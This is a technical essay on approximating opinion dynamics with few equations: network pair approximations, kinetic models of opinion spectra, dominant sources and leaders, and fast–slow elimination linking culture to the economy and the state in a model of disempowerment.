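Peralta and colleagues tested their method on six networks of 2,500 agents, who had four contacts each on average. Its predictions closely matched the simulated active links and fluctuations of *x* on all four random networks, including one where a few agents had 50 contacts. It failed on a ring and a square grid, where agents are linked only to those nearby. Blocks of agreement can grow in such networks, so an agent's opinion is related to the opinions of agents several steps away.

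Jędrzejewski compared the predicted and simulated levels of independence at which majorities disappear. When it took two contacts to change someone's mind and people had ten contacts on average, the simulation gave 0.2855. The pair approximation gave 0.2832, an error of less than 1%, while the mean-field approximation gave 1/3, an error of about 17%. The pair approximation became less accurate when the number of people needed to change someone's mind was close to the average number of contacts.

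The approximation also did worse on networks with high clustering, in which a person's contacts tend to know each other. Jędrzejewski used networks that start as a ring of neighbours and then redirected some ties at random, which reduces clustering. The approximation predicts the same result however many ties are redirected, because the average number of contacts stays the same. Its predictions matched the simulations only once roughly 60% of the ties had been redirected. Friendship networks are usually highly clustered, so this is a serious limitation for a model of culture.

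The formula for ρ is also wrong for sparse networks. It implies that disagreement dies out quickly if people have two contacts or fewer on average, but simulations on random networks show no sudden change at two. Pugliese and Castellano (2009), in *Heterogeneous pair approximation for voter models on networks*, removed this false prediction by letting the chance that a tie is active depend on how many contacts each of its two people has. For the ordinary voter model with more contacts, their results are close to those of the simpler version. The difference is larger for the invasion process, where the simpler version clearly overestimates disagreement when some people have far more contacts than others.

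*Voter models on weighted networks* (2010) found that even this refinement fails when some ties carry much more weight than others. Different regions of the network may then settle on different opinions, and the outcome depends on the detailed pattern of ties.

James Gleeson's approximate master equations are more detailed because they count people by their position, their number of contacts and how many of those contacts agree with the source. Peralta and Toral (2021), in *Binary-state dynamics on complex networks*, rank them as the most accurate of the methods that group people, followed by the pair approximation and then heterogeneous mean-field theory. Their version of the pair approximation keeps separate link counts for each contact group. The table gives the number of variables before removing any that the others determine.

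| Method | Everyone has 10 contacts | Contacts range from 1 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneous mean-field theory | 1 | 50 |
| Pair approximation | 3 | 150 |
| Approximate master equations | 22 | 2,650 |

The extra detail is most useful when people respond to a threshold, such as half of their contacts holding the other view, because an average doesn't show how many people are just below the threshold. But if the best-connected person in a population of N has about √N contacts, the number of variables in the approximate master equations grows in proportion to N, as it does in a simulation, which defeats the purpose of the reduction. All three methods also assume that contacts are otherwise random, so adding variables of this kind does not account for clustering.

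### When an algorithm chooses the contacts

The models above don't include a recommender system, the software that decides which people and posts a user sees. We can work out its likely effects by looking at which of their assumptions it would break.

Suggesting friends of friends creates triangles, in which a person's contacts also influence each other. Step 3 of the derivation treats those contacts as independent. The extra aggregate needed is the number of triplets (one person and two of their contacts), sorted by who disagrees with whom. *Localized active phase in the coevolving voter model with fixed links* (2026) gives one kind of triplet its own equation and approximates groups of four from pairs and triplets. Its networks are random and have few triangles, so clustered networks would also need a separate count of triangles.

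A feed can also show people less from contacts who disagree with them, without changing who their contacts are. Suppose it shows opposing posts half as often as agreeing ones, and people copy what they see. In a well-mixed population where 70% agree with the source, opposing posts make up 18% of what the majority sees instead of 30%, and 54% of what the minority sees instead of 70%. Copying then moves 0.162*h* of the population towards the majority each week and 0.124*h* away from it, compared with 0.21*h* in each direction without the filter. The filter slows copying in both directions, but it slows movement away from the majority more, so copying now enlarges majorities. Setting the source's own persuasion aside, two opposite majorities become possible when *a* is below 0.22*h*. The aggregate to track is the share of what people see that comes from someone they disagree with, which can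 be much lower than the share of their ties that are active.

If the software matches people by lasting political leanings, a model needs more than one count of active links. *Partisan voter model on complex networks* (2026) studies agents that each have a built-in preference for one position. Its pair approximation uses two variables for the population as a whole and four densities of active links, distinguished by the types of agent at the two ends.

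Finally, people may drop contacts who disagree with them. In coevolving voter models, a person facing a disagreement replaces the contact with someone who agrees, with probability *p*, and otherwise copies as before. Including the lost active links in step 4 gives, for an evenly split population,

ρ = ½[1 − 1/((1 − p)(m − 1))].

With four contacts on average, ρ falls from 0.333 at *p* = 0 to 0.167 at *p* = 0.5, and reaches zero at *p* = 2/3. At that point the population has separated into two camps with no ties between them, but *x* is still 0.5. A model with *x* alone cannot represent this separation, so ρ has to be a state variable or a known function of *p* and *x*.

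Some ties, such as those to relatives and colleagues, are hard to drop. *Localized active phase in the coevolving voter model with fixed links* shows that in the pair approximation, making a fraction *f* of ties permanent has the same effect as reducing *p* to p(1 − f). If half of all ties are permanent, ρ at *p* = 0.5 rises from 0.167 to 0.278, and four contacts per person are enough to prevent a complete split at any *p*. The paper separately analyzes how the permanent ties connect, because the averaged equations give the same result whether those ties join the whole population or form small isolated groups.

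## How can a whole spectrum of opinions be followed with equations?

The models so far gave each person one of two positions, but many opinions come in degrees. Someone can mildly support a ban on some use of AI or fiercely oppose it. Let *w* be a person's opinion on a scale from −1 to 1, with the extremes at the ends. A density f(w, t) then replaces the share *x*. The area under its curve between any two points on the scale is the share of people whose opinions lie between those points at time *t*.

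One equation for this curve replaces thousands of agents, but a computer still has to track its height at a hundred points or more. Under some rules of conversation, the mean and variance of the curve follow their own equations, so a modeller who needs only those two numbers doesn't have to track the rest of the curve.

### The rule for one conversation

Toscani (2006), in *Kinetic models of opinion formation*, borrowed a method from the physics of gases, which derives the behaviour of a whole gas from collisions between pairs of molecules. Conversations take the place of collisions. When someone with opinion *w* talks to someone with opinion w*, the first person's new opinion is

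w′ = w − γP(w)(w − w*) + ηD(w),

and the partner changes by the same rule with the roles swapped.

The term with γ represents compromise. If γ is 0.01 and *P* is 1, someone at 0.2 who talks to someone at 0.8 closes 1% of the gap and moves to 0.206. The term with η is a random change with mean zero and variance σ². *Recent advances in opinion modeling* (Albi, Pareschi and colleagues, 2016) calls it self-thinking, because it represents what people work out or read by themselves. The functions *P* and *D* lie between 0 and 1 and can shrink towards the ends of the scale, on the assumption that extreme opinions are harder to change. *D* also has to keep the random change from pushing anyone past −1 or 1.

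Düring and Wright (2025) point out in *PDE-constrained optimal control of a leader-follower opinion formation model* that the random term η includes the influence of outside media. Giving η a mean of zero therefore assumes that all such influence is unbiased, so a source with an agenda needs its own term.

### From conversations to a density

Suppose everyone is equally likely to talk to everyone else, and the opinions of two partners are unrelated before they meet. This is the mean-field approximation again, now for a whole spectrum. Toscani's Boltzmann-type equation, named after the physicist who derived the original for gases, then gives the rate of change of the population average of any quantity φ(w):

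d/dt ∫ φ(w) f(w, t) dw = ⟨∫∫ [φ(w′) − φ(w)] f(w, t) f(w*, t) dw dw*⟩.

The square bracket is the change in φ that one conversation causes. The double integral averages it over all pairs of partners, and the angle brackets average it over the random term. Setting φ to *w* gives an equation for the mean opinion, and setting it to *w*² gives one for the variance. If φ is 1 on some stretch of the scale and 0 elsewhere, the equation gives the number of people who enter the stretch minus the number who leave.

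This equation is hard to solve, so Toscani considered the case of very many conversations that each change very little. Both γ and σ² shrink towards zero, the number of conversations grows to compensate, and the ratio v = σ²/γ stays fixed. Someone who has ten conversations a week and closes 1% of the gap in each has a compromise rate *h* of 0.1 per week. (The letter is the same as for copying because the two rates play the same part.) With *P* equal to 1, Toscani proved that the Boltzmann-type equation turns into a Fokker–Planck equation, which in weekly rates is

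∂f/∂t = h ∂/∂w[(w − m) f] + (vh/2) ∂²/∂w²[D(w)² f].

Here *m* is the mean opinion. The first term moves everyone towards the mean at a speed of *h* times their distance from it. Individual partners don't appear in the equation because a person who has many small conversations responds to the average partner. The second term spreads the density out, like ink diffusing in water, and more slowly wherever *D* is small.

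The ratio *v* measures the strength of noise relative to compromise, and *v* must stay fixed for the limit to work. If σ² shrinks faster than γ, the noise disappears and everyone converges on the mean. If σ² shrinks more slowly, the compromise disappears.

### One hump or two

The most convenient choice is noise with a variance proportional to 1 − w², which means D(w) = √(1 − w²). In the rule for a single conversation, this noise could push someone near an extreme past the end of the scale. Toscani therefore used a slightly weaker version that becomes the same in the limit. The density then settles at

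f(w) ∝ (1 + w)^((1 + m)/v − 1) · (1 − w)^((1 − m)/v − 1),

a beta distribution stretched to run from −1 to 1.

A modeller who wants only the mean and the variance *V* doesn't have to solve for the density. Multiplying the Fokker–Planck equation by *w* or *w*² and integrating gives

dm/dt = 0
dV/dt = vh(1 − m² − V) − 2hV.

Compromise shrinks the variance through the last term. The noise adds to it in proportion to the population average of 1 − w², which is exactly 1 − m² − V. No unknown quantity appears, so the two equations are closed without any approximation beyond the Fokker–Planck equation itself. In general, the equation for the average of any power of *w* contains only that power and lower ones. The variance settles at

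V = v(1 − m²)/(2 + v).

For a mean of zero, the three kinds of shape are:

| Noise ratio *v* | Resting variance | Shape of the density | Share with *w* above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | One hump, in the centre | 35% |
| 1 | 0.333 | Flat | 40% |
| 2 | 0.500 | Two humps, at the extremes | 44% |

The last column gives the vote for the ban described in the opening section. The threshold there was 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.2 on the scale used here. If the shape of the opinion distribution is known, its mean and variance determine the vote.

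The two humps form because the noise fades at the extremes, so people who wander there tend to stay a while. *Kinetic SIS opinion-driven models with asymmetric awareness feedback* (2026), which couples opinions to the spread of an epidemic, finds polarized opinions when the noise ratio is above 1 and consensus when it is below. In the equation here, the dividing line is at 1 only when the mean is zero. For other means, opinions pile up at both extremes when *v* is above 1 + |m|, form a central hump when *v* is below 1 − |m|, and in between pile up only at the extreme on the same side as the mean. Toscani's remark that this density tends to infinity at both ends is therefore true only for strong noise.

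As *v* grows without limit, everyone ends up at one extreme or the other and the variance approaches 1 − m². This limit is the two-opinion population of the earlier sections, whose variance is twice its opinion diversity.

The closed equations depend on two assumptions that are hard to check: that people at the extremes compromise as readily as anyone else, and that the noise has a particular form. Toscani also solved the case D(w) = 1 − w², where the noise fades faster near the ends. With a mean of zero and *v* equal to 1, the density is then zero at both extremes and peaks at about −0.71 and 0.71. Its variance is about 0.28, less than the 0.333 of the flat density. A population with two camps can therefore have a smaller variance than one without, which is a problem for using variance as a measure of culture. The variance equation is also no longer closed in this case, because it contains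 the average of *w*⁴, and the equation for that average contains the average of *w*⁶.

### A source that pulls on everyone

Suppose a dominant source promotes position *s* and everyone moves towards it at a rate *b*, in proportion to their distance from it. This adds one term to the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂f/∂t = h ∂/∂w[(w − m) f] + b ∂/∂w[(w − s) f] + (vh/2) ∂²/∂w²[(1 − w²) f].

The same multiplication and integration give

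dm/dt = b(s − m)
dV/dt = vh(1 − m² − V) − 2(h + b)V.

Both equations are still closed, because the pull of the source is linear in *w*. With *h* = 0.1, *b* = 0.02, *v* = 1, a source at 0.5 and a flat starting density, the mean rises from 0 to 0.5, covering half the distance in about 35 weeks, and the variance falls from 0.333 to 0.221. One possible measure of source alignment for a spectrum is the average squared distance between people and the source, V + (m − s)², which falls from 0.583 to 0.221.

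The mean opinion ends up exactly at the source's position, but the most common opinions are near 1, because the source has moved the population towards that side and the noise still traps people at the extreme. A modeller who tracked only the mean would wrongly conclude that the public had adopted the source's moderate view.

In these equations even a weak source eventually brings the mean all the way to *s*, because nothing pulls it back. If people also drift towards the neutral position at a rate *a*, the equation for the mean becomes

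dm/dt = b(s − m) − am.

When the source is at the extreme *s* = 1, substituting x = (1 + m)/2 gives the equation of the standing example, dx/dt = b + a/2 − (a + b)x. With *a* and *b* at 0.02, *m* settles at 0.5, so *x* settles at 0.75, as before. The average opinion can therefore follow the same equation in a model with a full spectrum of opinions as in a model with only two.

The source might also adjust its effort. Albi and colleagues describe a policy maker or a social media company that chooses, one short step at a time, how hard to push everyone in the same direction. It weighs the average squared distance from its target against the effort of pushing. If both people in every pair are equally willing to compromise, this strategy brings the mean opinion to the target but doesn't guarantee that people agree. Albi and colleagues get people to agree by letting the push depend on who is talking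 to whom, which requires a source that can treat people differently.

### When people ignore distant opinions

In a bounded confidence model, people respond only to opinions within some distance *r* of their own. Among equals, this leaves the mean alone. Two people either both listen or both ignore each other, so their movements cancel, as a formula in Albi and colleagues' survey for the sum of two opinions shows. But compromise now reduces the variance at the rate

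h ∫∫ (w − w*)² f(w) f(w*) dw dw*, over pairs less than *r* apart,

and *m* and *V* do not determine how many such pairs there are. The equation for the variance is no longer closed.

With a source that people heed only if it is close to their own view, the equation for the mean loses closure too:

dm/dt = b ∫ (s − w) f(w) dw, over opinions less than *r* from *s*.

Two populations can have the same mean, *m* = 0, and the same variance, *V* = 0.333, but respond differently to the same source. Suppose that opinions in one are spread evenly over the scale, while in the other half of the people are at −0.58 and half at 0.58. If everybody listened, a source at *s* = 1 would move the mean of either population at the rate *b*. If people listen only within a distance of 0.4, the source reaches a fifth of the evenly spread population and moves its mean at 0.04*b*, but it reaches nobody in the divided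 population. If the distance is 0.5, the mean moves at 0.06*b* in the evenly spread population and at 0.21*b* in the divided one, where the source now reaches everyone at 0.58. No formula in *m* and *V* alone can therefore give the right rate for both populations.

One remedy is to assume that opinions follow a beta distribution. At each moment, the modeller uses the beta distribution with the current mean and variance to calculate the integral. For a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.333, this distribution is flat, so the assumption is exact for the first population and wrong for the second. A beta distribution can have one hump inside the scale or a pile-up at each end, but not two humps inside. Bounded confidence tends to produce separate camps at intermediate positions, so the assumption is likely to fail in the cases that bounded confidence was added to represent. If the camps are stable,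 it is better to track each camp's size and mean opinion.

Stubbornness also makes the equation for the mean depend on more than the mean and variance. Toscani considered people whose willingness to compromise depends on their opinion *w* as P(w) = 1 − w², so it falls to zero at the extremes. The mean *m* then changes at a rate of *h* times (M₃ − mM₂), where M₂ and M₃ are the averages of *w*² and *w*³. Suppose 90% of people are neutral and 10% are at the extreme of 1. The mean is 0.1 and starts to rise at 0.09*h*, because the neutral people move towards the extremists, who never move. Two populations with the same mean and variance can therefore move in different directions, depending on which side has the more extreme members.

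### Leaders as a dominant source

*Boltzmann and Fokker–Planck equations modelling opinion formation* (Düring, Markowich and colleagues, 2009) introduced strong leaders into this framework. The population consists of leaders and followers, each group with its own density. Followers compromise with both groups, but leaders compromise only with other leaders. The leaders resemble the zealots of the two-opinion models, except that they can influence each other.

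Leaders are the kinetic model's version of a dominant source. If followers respond to all leaders equally, the leaders pull on a follower exactly as a single source at their mean opinion would. In the limit of many small opinion changes, disagreements among the leaders have no effect on the followers.

Unlike in the earlier equations, a conversation with a leader in Düring and Wright's version of the model brings as much noise, relative to compromise, as one with a follower. With noise proportional to 1 − w², the followers' variance then settles at v(1 − s²)/(2 + v), however often they hear from leaders. In the example with the source at 0.5, the variance is 0.25 instead of 0.221. A stronger source therefore makes a population more uniform if everyone understands its broadcast alike, but may not if each person interprets it differently.

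Leaders can also have a strategy. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026), a comparison of models of opinion manipulation, describes leaders who try both to move towards a goal opinion and to stay close to the followers' mean. When everyone influences everyone equally, the mean opinions of both groups still settle at the goal, and the leaders' concessions only change how they get there. This result does not hold under bounded confidence, because followers whose opinions are too far from the leaders' do not respond.

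Düring and Wright treat the choice of strategy as an optimisation problem. The leaders change the opinions they display to bring followers close to a target position, and the model subtracts a penalty for the effort. Düring and Wright proved that a best strategy exists, and they compute strategies numerically with the full densities of both groups as the constraint. Many earlier researchers used methods that need less computation and give good but not optimal strategies, because each person's movement depends on the whole density and the full calculation is demanding. For a small coupled model, it would be simpler to make *s* a state variable, with an equation for how the source adjusts its position to the public, the market or the law.

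Instead of strictly dividing people into leaders and followers, Düring and Wolfram (2015), in *Opinion dynamics*, give the density another coordinate, which can represent a person's degree of leadership or where the person lives. This adds a dimension to the equation. Other extensions change the conversation itself. *Emergence of condensation patterns in kinetic equations for opinion dynamics* (2024) adds pressure to conform to a group, and its equation reduces to the ordinary one when that pressure is zero.

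### Opinions and social position

People's opinions also affect who they spend time with. A full density would then need one coordinate for opinion and at least one for social position, and equations of this type take a lot of computation to solve in about four or more dimensions. *Clustering in co-evolving opinion dynamics* (Zimper, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues, 2026) reduces such a model by eliminating the opinion coordinate.

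Their agents each have an opinion and a position in a social space, which might represent party and ideology. The space replaces a network of individual ties, and agents influence each other's opinions if their positions are close enough. Without feedback, nearby agents also attract each other socially, whatever their opinions. With feedback, they attract each other if they are on the same side of the issue and repel each other if they are on opposite sides.

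The reduced equations track two functions of social position *y* (written *x* in the paper): the density of agents, ρ(y, t), and that density weighted by opinion, j(y, t). The ratio j/ρ is the average opinion at that position. The equations also include a random term, proportional to 1/√N for *N* agents, because when clusters meet and merge depends partly on chance. This term makes them stochastic partial differential equations.

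Without feedback, only the noise in the equations needs a closure, because the random movement of *j* depends on the local average of squared opinions. Zimper and colleagues give this average its own equation and drop the noise in it, which is a small correction to an already small term. With feedback, whether two agents attract or repel each other depends on their individual opinions, which *j* and ρ do not contain. The closure is to assume that everyone at the same social position holds the same opinion.

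Zimper and colleagues compared the reduced equations with simulations of 1,000 agents, running each 1,000 times. They measured how many clusters formed, how concentrated the agents were in social space, and how much opinions varied between positions.

| Version and starting point | Agreement with the agents |
|---|---|
| No feedback, one or two social dimensions | Close on all three measures |
| Feedback, four clusters that each agree internally | Good at first, worse later |
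| Feedback, positions and opinions spread evenly | Much worse |
| Feedback, spread evenly, with two popular social positions | Fairly good, but about 80% of runs end in one cluster instead of 90% |

The closure's assumption of local agreement explains the results with feedback. In the run with four clusters, the assumption holds at the start and fails when clusters with different opinions merge. With an even spread, it is wrong at the start for about half of all pairs of agents, which is no better than guessing. The error then falls quickly as neighbours come to agree, so Zimper and colleagues suggest simulating the agents briefly before switching to the reduced equations. The equations with feedback also divide by ρ, which makes the computation unstable where there are few agents.

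The reduced equations run about 100 times faster than the equation for the full density, and their run time does not depend on the number of agents. The agent simulation's run time grows faster than the number of agents.

Zimper and colleagues also applied the version with feedback to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They placed 1,355 respondents from 1975 by party and ideology, and used their answers on whether the government should cover medical bills as opinions. By 2016, the survey data, the agent simulation and the reduced equations all showed a single main cluster. However, they compared only snapshots from three years, didn't measure the fit numerically, and took the parameters from earlier work that had already fitted the agent model to this survey. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the reduced equations follow the agent simulation than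 that either model explains American opinion.

Functions over a social space are still too large for a model with a few cultural variables. The average opinion of the whole population would be a poor replacement, because it hardly moves in the opinion model while several clusters with different opinions merge into fewer. Agents influence each other equally, so only chance can shift the average, and with the settings of the one-dimensional tests it typically drifts by only about 0.05 over a full run. A small model of the merging would have to track each cluster's size and average opinion, along with the rate at which clusters merge.

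## What happens when opinions change faster than the economy and the state?

The opinion equations so far had fixed rates. In a model of disempowerment the rates move too, because a source that gains money or legal privileges can reach more people. If opinions settle within months while the economy and the state take years to change, a modeller can drop the equation for opinions and keep only the value at which they settle. This is adiabatic elimination, the step that earlier removed the active links from the equation for *x*. It works as follows:

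1. Hold the economic and political variables fixed.
2. Find the value at which opinions settle. It is a function of the variables held fixed.
3. Let the economic and political variables move again, and put that function wherever their equations contain opinions.

The physicist Hermann Haken developed a general theory in which a few slow variables govern many fast ones, and Wolfgang Weidlich applied it to mathematical models of societies. *Epidemic Propagation under Evolutionary Behavioral Dynamics* (2022) uses the method to model precautions against a disease. When people adjust their behaviour much faster than infection spreads, the behavioural equations can be eliminated. The remaining equation could equally describe a government that imposes social distancing whenever infections exceed a threshold.

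### A source that gains weight as people agree with it

Let *y* be the dominant source's economic and political weight, on a scale from 0 to 1. It might combine the source's revenue with its access to legislators. Suppose the weight moves towards the share of people who agree with the source:

dy/dt = e(x − y).

Here *e* is a rate per week. Weight buys reach, so let b = 0.06y, and let *a* be 0.02 as before. The linear equation for the average opinion becomes

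dx/dt = 0.06y + 0.01 − (0.02 + 0.06y)x.

With *y* held fixed, *x* settles at

x*(y) = (6y + 1)/(6y + 2),

and the whole loop reduces to one equation:

dy/dt = e[(6y + 1)/(6y + 2) − y].

At *y* = 0.2, the settled share is 0.69. The actual share is a little lower while *y* is rising, because opinions are always catching up with a moving target. The size of this lag follows from a short argument. If *x* is a distance ℓ below x*, it rises at the rate (a + b)ℓ. To keep pace, it has to rise as fast as x* does, which is the slope of x* times dy/dt. Setting the two equal gives

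ℓ ≈ [6/(6y + 2)²] · e(x* − y)/(a + b).

At *y* = 0.2, this is about 8.9*e*. The table compares a slow economy with one that changes ten times as fast. In the last two rows, opinions are assumed to start evenly split.

| | *e* = 0.002 | *e* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of opinions relative to the source's weight, at *y* = 0.2 | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| Estimated lag at *y* = 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
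| Weeks for *y* to rise from 0.2 to 0.5, one equation | 380 | 38 |
| Weeks for the same rise, both equations | about 400 | 53 |

Opinions cause a delay of 15 to 20 weeks in both columns. This delay is about 5% of the total time when the economy is slow and about 40% when it is fast. The estimated lag in the second column is also too large to trust, because the argument behind the estimate relies on the lag being small.

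The loop settles where y = x*(y), which gives 6y² − 4y − 1 = 0 and *y* = 0.86. If the source's weight had stayed at 0.2, agreement would have stopped at 0.69, so the feedback adds 17 percentage points. The resting point is the same for every value of *e*, because the lag disappears once *y* stops changing. Elimination can therefore predict the correct final level of agreement but be wrong about when it is reached.

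A formula that holds at equilibrium may fail before the system gets there. *Corruption as a self-sustained collective state in political systems* (Crokidakis and Filho, 2026) models political power *P* as growing with corruption *C* and decaying on its own, with dP/dt = ηC − μP. At equilibrium, power equals ηC/μ for any values of η and μ. Before then, it also depends on its initial level. A modeller could use the equilibrium formula throughout only if power adjusted much faster than corruption.

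### Conditions for elimination

Andrey Tikhonov and Israel Gradshtein independently proved the first theorems on when elimination works. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* gives a version in terms of a small number ε, which is roughly the slow rate divided by the fast one. In the first column of the table, ε is 1/16. The theorem has these conditions:

- For every value of the slow variables that the model will visit, the fast variable has a resting state that attracts it, and the rate of recovery never falls below some fixed positive number.
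- The fast variable starts close enough to that state to move towards it.
- The equations change smoothly, without jumps in their rates.

The fast variable then soon settles to within a distance proportional to ε of its resting value. The error in the slow variable is also proportional to ε at first, but the theorem's bound on this error grows exponentially with time. The guarantee therefore covers a limited period, unless the modeller knows more about the slow equation, such as that it leads to a stable resting point.

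Neil Fenichel's theorem, which Kuehn (2011) reviews in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, guarantees that for small enough ε there is a curve close to x*(y) along which the full system moves. On this curve *x* is a function of *y*, so a single equation describes the loop exactly. Subtracting the lag ℓ from x* is the first correction towards the curve. Further corrections bring the formula closer, but only up to a point, because the series usually doesn't converge. In an example in *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems*, the best place to stop is after about 1/ε terms. By that rule, the best place to stop is after about 16 terms when ε is 1/16, but after only one or two when it is 0.6, as in the second column.

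If opinions have two stable majorities for the same *y*, there are two functions x*(y), each giving a different slow equation, so the model has to record which majority currently holds. If the rates are too close to eliminate the opinion variables, one can keep both equations or add a memory term that makes the economy depend on past values as well as present ones.

Elimination also removes some kinds of behaviour. Two coupled equations can overshoot their resting point and swing back, which a single equation for *y* can't do. *On fast-slow consensus networks with a dynamic weight* (2019) warns that models which treat one process as infinitely slow miss effects of this sort. For example, suppose that in the two linear equations from the opening section, people turn against AI as its economic role grows. Culture and the economy both recover at 0.1 a year, culture pushes the economy at 0.3,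 and the economy pushes culture at −0.3. The full model then swings around its resting state with a period of about 21 years. If a modeller eliminates culture, even though it recovers no faster than the economy, the economy returns smoothly and is almost back within a few years. A forecast of public backlash made this way would miss the swings, which might be its most interesting feature.

### Failure at a tipping point

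Elimination works only if opinions recover quickly from disturbances, which they may stop doing. Under the nonlinear rule in which it takes two contacts to change someone's mind, with *h* = 1 and *a* = 0.02, copying keeps agreement with the source low when few people agree with it. The table shows how this low-agreement state changes as the source becomes more persuasive.

| Source rate *b* | Share who agree | Recovery rate per week | Weeks to halve a disturbance |
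|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| 0.115 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 5.4 |
| 0.118 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 17 |

Just above 0.118, the low-agreement state meets an unstable one and both disappear, so opinions can settle only at 99% agreement. A modeller who had replaced *x* with the low resting value would then have no value to use. The method becomes inaccurate even before this threshold, because opinions near it recover so slowly that they are no longer the fast variable. In Kuehn's definition of a critical transition, the slow variables carry the system to the end of an attracting branch, and the fast variable then jumps.

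If *b* rises by 0.0001 a week, opinions jump to the new majority roughly a year after *b* crosses the threshold, when it is about 0.123. If *b* rises ten times as fast, it reaches about 0.14 before opinions complete the jump. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* shows that, for this type of threshold, the distance *b* moves past the threshold before the jump grows with the two-thirds power of its speed. A government that noticed the danger shortly after the threshold could in principle still weaken the source in time to prevent the jump. Weakening it afterwards would not help, because agreement would stay at 99% even if *b* fell back to zero. In the worked case above, *b* never exceeds 0.06, so a tipping point of this kind would need a source about twice as persuasive.

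The slowing recovery is a possible warning sign. Random fluctuations also grow, because each disturbance lasts longer. Kuehn shows that their variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate if the random shocks keep the same strength. At *b* = 0.115, the variance would be about seven times as large as without a source.

However, both signs can also appear without a jump. If there is no source and the copying rate *h* rises slowly, an even split of opinion recovers from disturbances more and more slowly as *h* approaches the lock-in threshold of 0.04. Above the threshold, either opinion can become the majority, but its share grows gradually from 50%, reaching 58% at *h* = 0.041 and 72% at *h* = 0.05. Kuehn does not count such a change as a critical transition. A large enough random shock can also push a population into a different state before the threshold is reached, with less warning.

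### Opinions that keep fluctuating

Fast opinions may never settle, because news, campaigns and chance keep moving them. The slow equations must then use an average over these fluctuations, a method called averaging. In a linear example by Peralta and colleagues, the variance of a fast variable around the slow value it follows is inversely proportional to population size, even when the slow value fluctuates much more widely.

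The quantity to average is the readout, the function through which an economic or political equation uses the opinions. In the worked case the readout is *x* itself, so the average of *x* is enough. Suppose instead that a parliament works on restricting the source only in weeks when more than half of the public opposes it. Opposition averages 45%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, opposition is above 50% in 16% of weeks, so the correct input is 0.16. Applying the rule to the average opposition of 45% would give zero, as if the parliament never worked on the restriction.

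For a smooth readout *R*, the difference is approximately half its second derivative times the variance of *x*:

average of R(x) ≈ R(average of x) + ½R″ · variance of x.

The error from applying R to the average opinion, instead of averaging R(x) over all opinions, is often small. For example, if R(x) = x² and opinions have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the result is 0.25 instead of the correct 0.26. The error matters when R is steep or has a threshold, as in elections and majority votes.

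When the source itself fluctuates, the speed of the fluctuations determines whether the modeller should average *b* before or after finding the resting value of *x*. Suppose *b* alternates between 0 and 0.04, so that it averages 0.02, and let *a* be 0.02 again with ordinary copying. If *b* switches every week, opinions change too slowly to follow it, and *x* stays within 0.003 of 0.75, the resting value for the average *b*. The modeller should therefore average *b* first. The averaging theorem in *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* covers this case, where a periodic influence repeats much faster than the variable responds. If *b* switches every ten years, *x* settles at 0.5 and 0.833 in turn and averages about 0.67, so the modeller should find the resting value for each *b* and then average the two.

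If random changes in opinion switch a population between two majorities many times before the economy changes much, the economic equation can use an average over both, weighted by the time spent in each. If switches are rarer, the model has to keep the current majority as a variable.

### When the economy settles first

A modeller can also eliminate the economy. If *e* is much larger than the rates at which people change their minds, the source's weight follows its support almost at once. Setting *y* equal to *x* in the worked case gives

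dx/dt = 0.01 + 0.04x − 0.06x².

The resting value is again 0.86, but agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in 34 weeks, compared with about eight years when *e* = 0.002 and *y* starts at 0.2. The reduced equation also describes a different starting position. From an even split and a weight of 0.2, fast opinions first move to 0.69 while the weight stays fixed, whereas a fast economy first raises the weight to 0.5 while opinions stay fixed. Both orders end at the same resting point because this model has only one. In a model with several, they could lead to different ones.

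In recent work on social influence, opinions can be either the faster or the slower variable. *On a Co-evolving Opinion-Leadership Model in Social Networks* (2026) suggests that in offline communities people quickly adapt what they say to peer pressure, while leadership depends on reputation and changes slowly. For online networks, it considers leaders who rise and fall faster than opinions change. *Selective Adaptation of Beliefs and Communication on Cellular Sheaves* (2026) separates private beliefs from what people express in public. Either can change faster, and for each case the paper derives a limit on how far the slower one can drift while the faster one settles.

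### Is culture fast or slow?

The economist Gérard Roland argued in 2004 that culture (values, beliefs and social norms) is a slow-moving institution, while political institutions can change quickly. On this view, a model should let markets and laws settle first and treat culture as the slow variable. Climate models that insert equilibrium opinions assume instead that opinions settle first.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect culture to change faster. Companies already test many versions of a message and keep the most engaging one, and AI systems could do this for stories, arguments and whole ideologies. People have so far passed ideas on slowly, which has limited how fast an ideology could adapt. Without that limit, customs that took centuries to develop could disappear before people learn to resist what replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues give no measured rates for these changes.

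Faster cultural change would not by itself justify eliminating the cultural variables from the model. Elimination depends on how fast culture changes relative to the economy and the state, and AI could speed up investment and hiring too. If culture and the economy both changed ten times as fast, the worked case would take a tenth of the time, with the same relative lag. The state is more likely to remain slow relative to culture, since Kulveit and colleagues also expect regulators to fall behind the deployment of AI.

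Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for things that change at different speeds. The sorting below is based on what seems plausible, without any measurements.

| | Weeks to months | Years to decades |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | Views on a current issue; public statements; whom people follow online | Moral values; religion; national identity; trust in strangers |
| Economy | Prices; advertising budgets; choice of products | Skills; factories and data centres; the distribution of wealth |
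| State | Enforcement priorities; emergency orders | Constitutions; electoral systems; the competence of agencies |

A model can include both speeds of culture. Suppose that a share *v* of the people who reconsider independently choose the source's position, instead of always half, and that *v* stands for the values they fall back on. Opinions then settle at

x* = (b + av)/(a + b).

With *a* and *b* both at 0.02 and *v* at one half, this is 0.75, as before. Now let values drift towards the opinions that people around them hold:

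dv/dt = s(x − v).

If *s* is 0.0005 per week, values close half of a fixed gap in about 27 years. Eliminating the fast opinions gives dv/dt = (s/2)(1 − v), so the share of people who disagree with the source halves every 53 years, from 25% to 12.5% and eventually towards zero. Treating values as constant therefore causes an error of less than 2 percentage points in a five-year model, but a model of a century has to let them change because the dissent that independent thinking seemed to protect slowly disappears.

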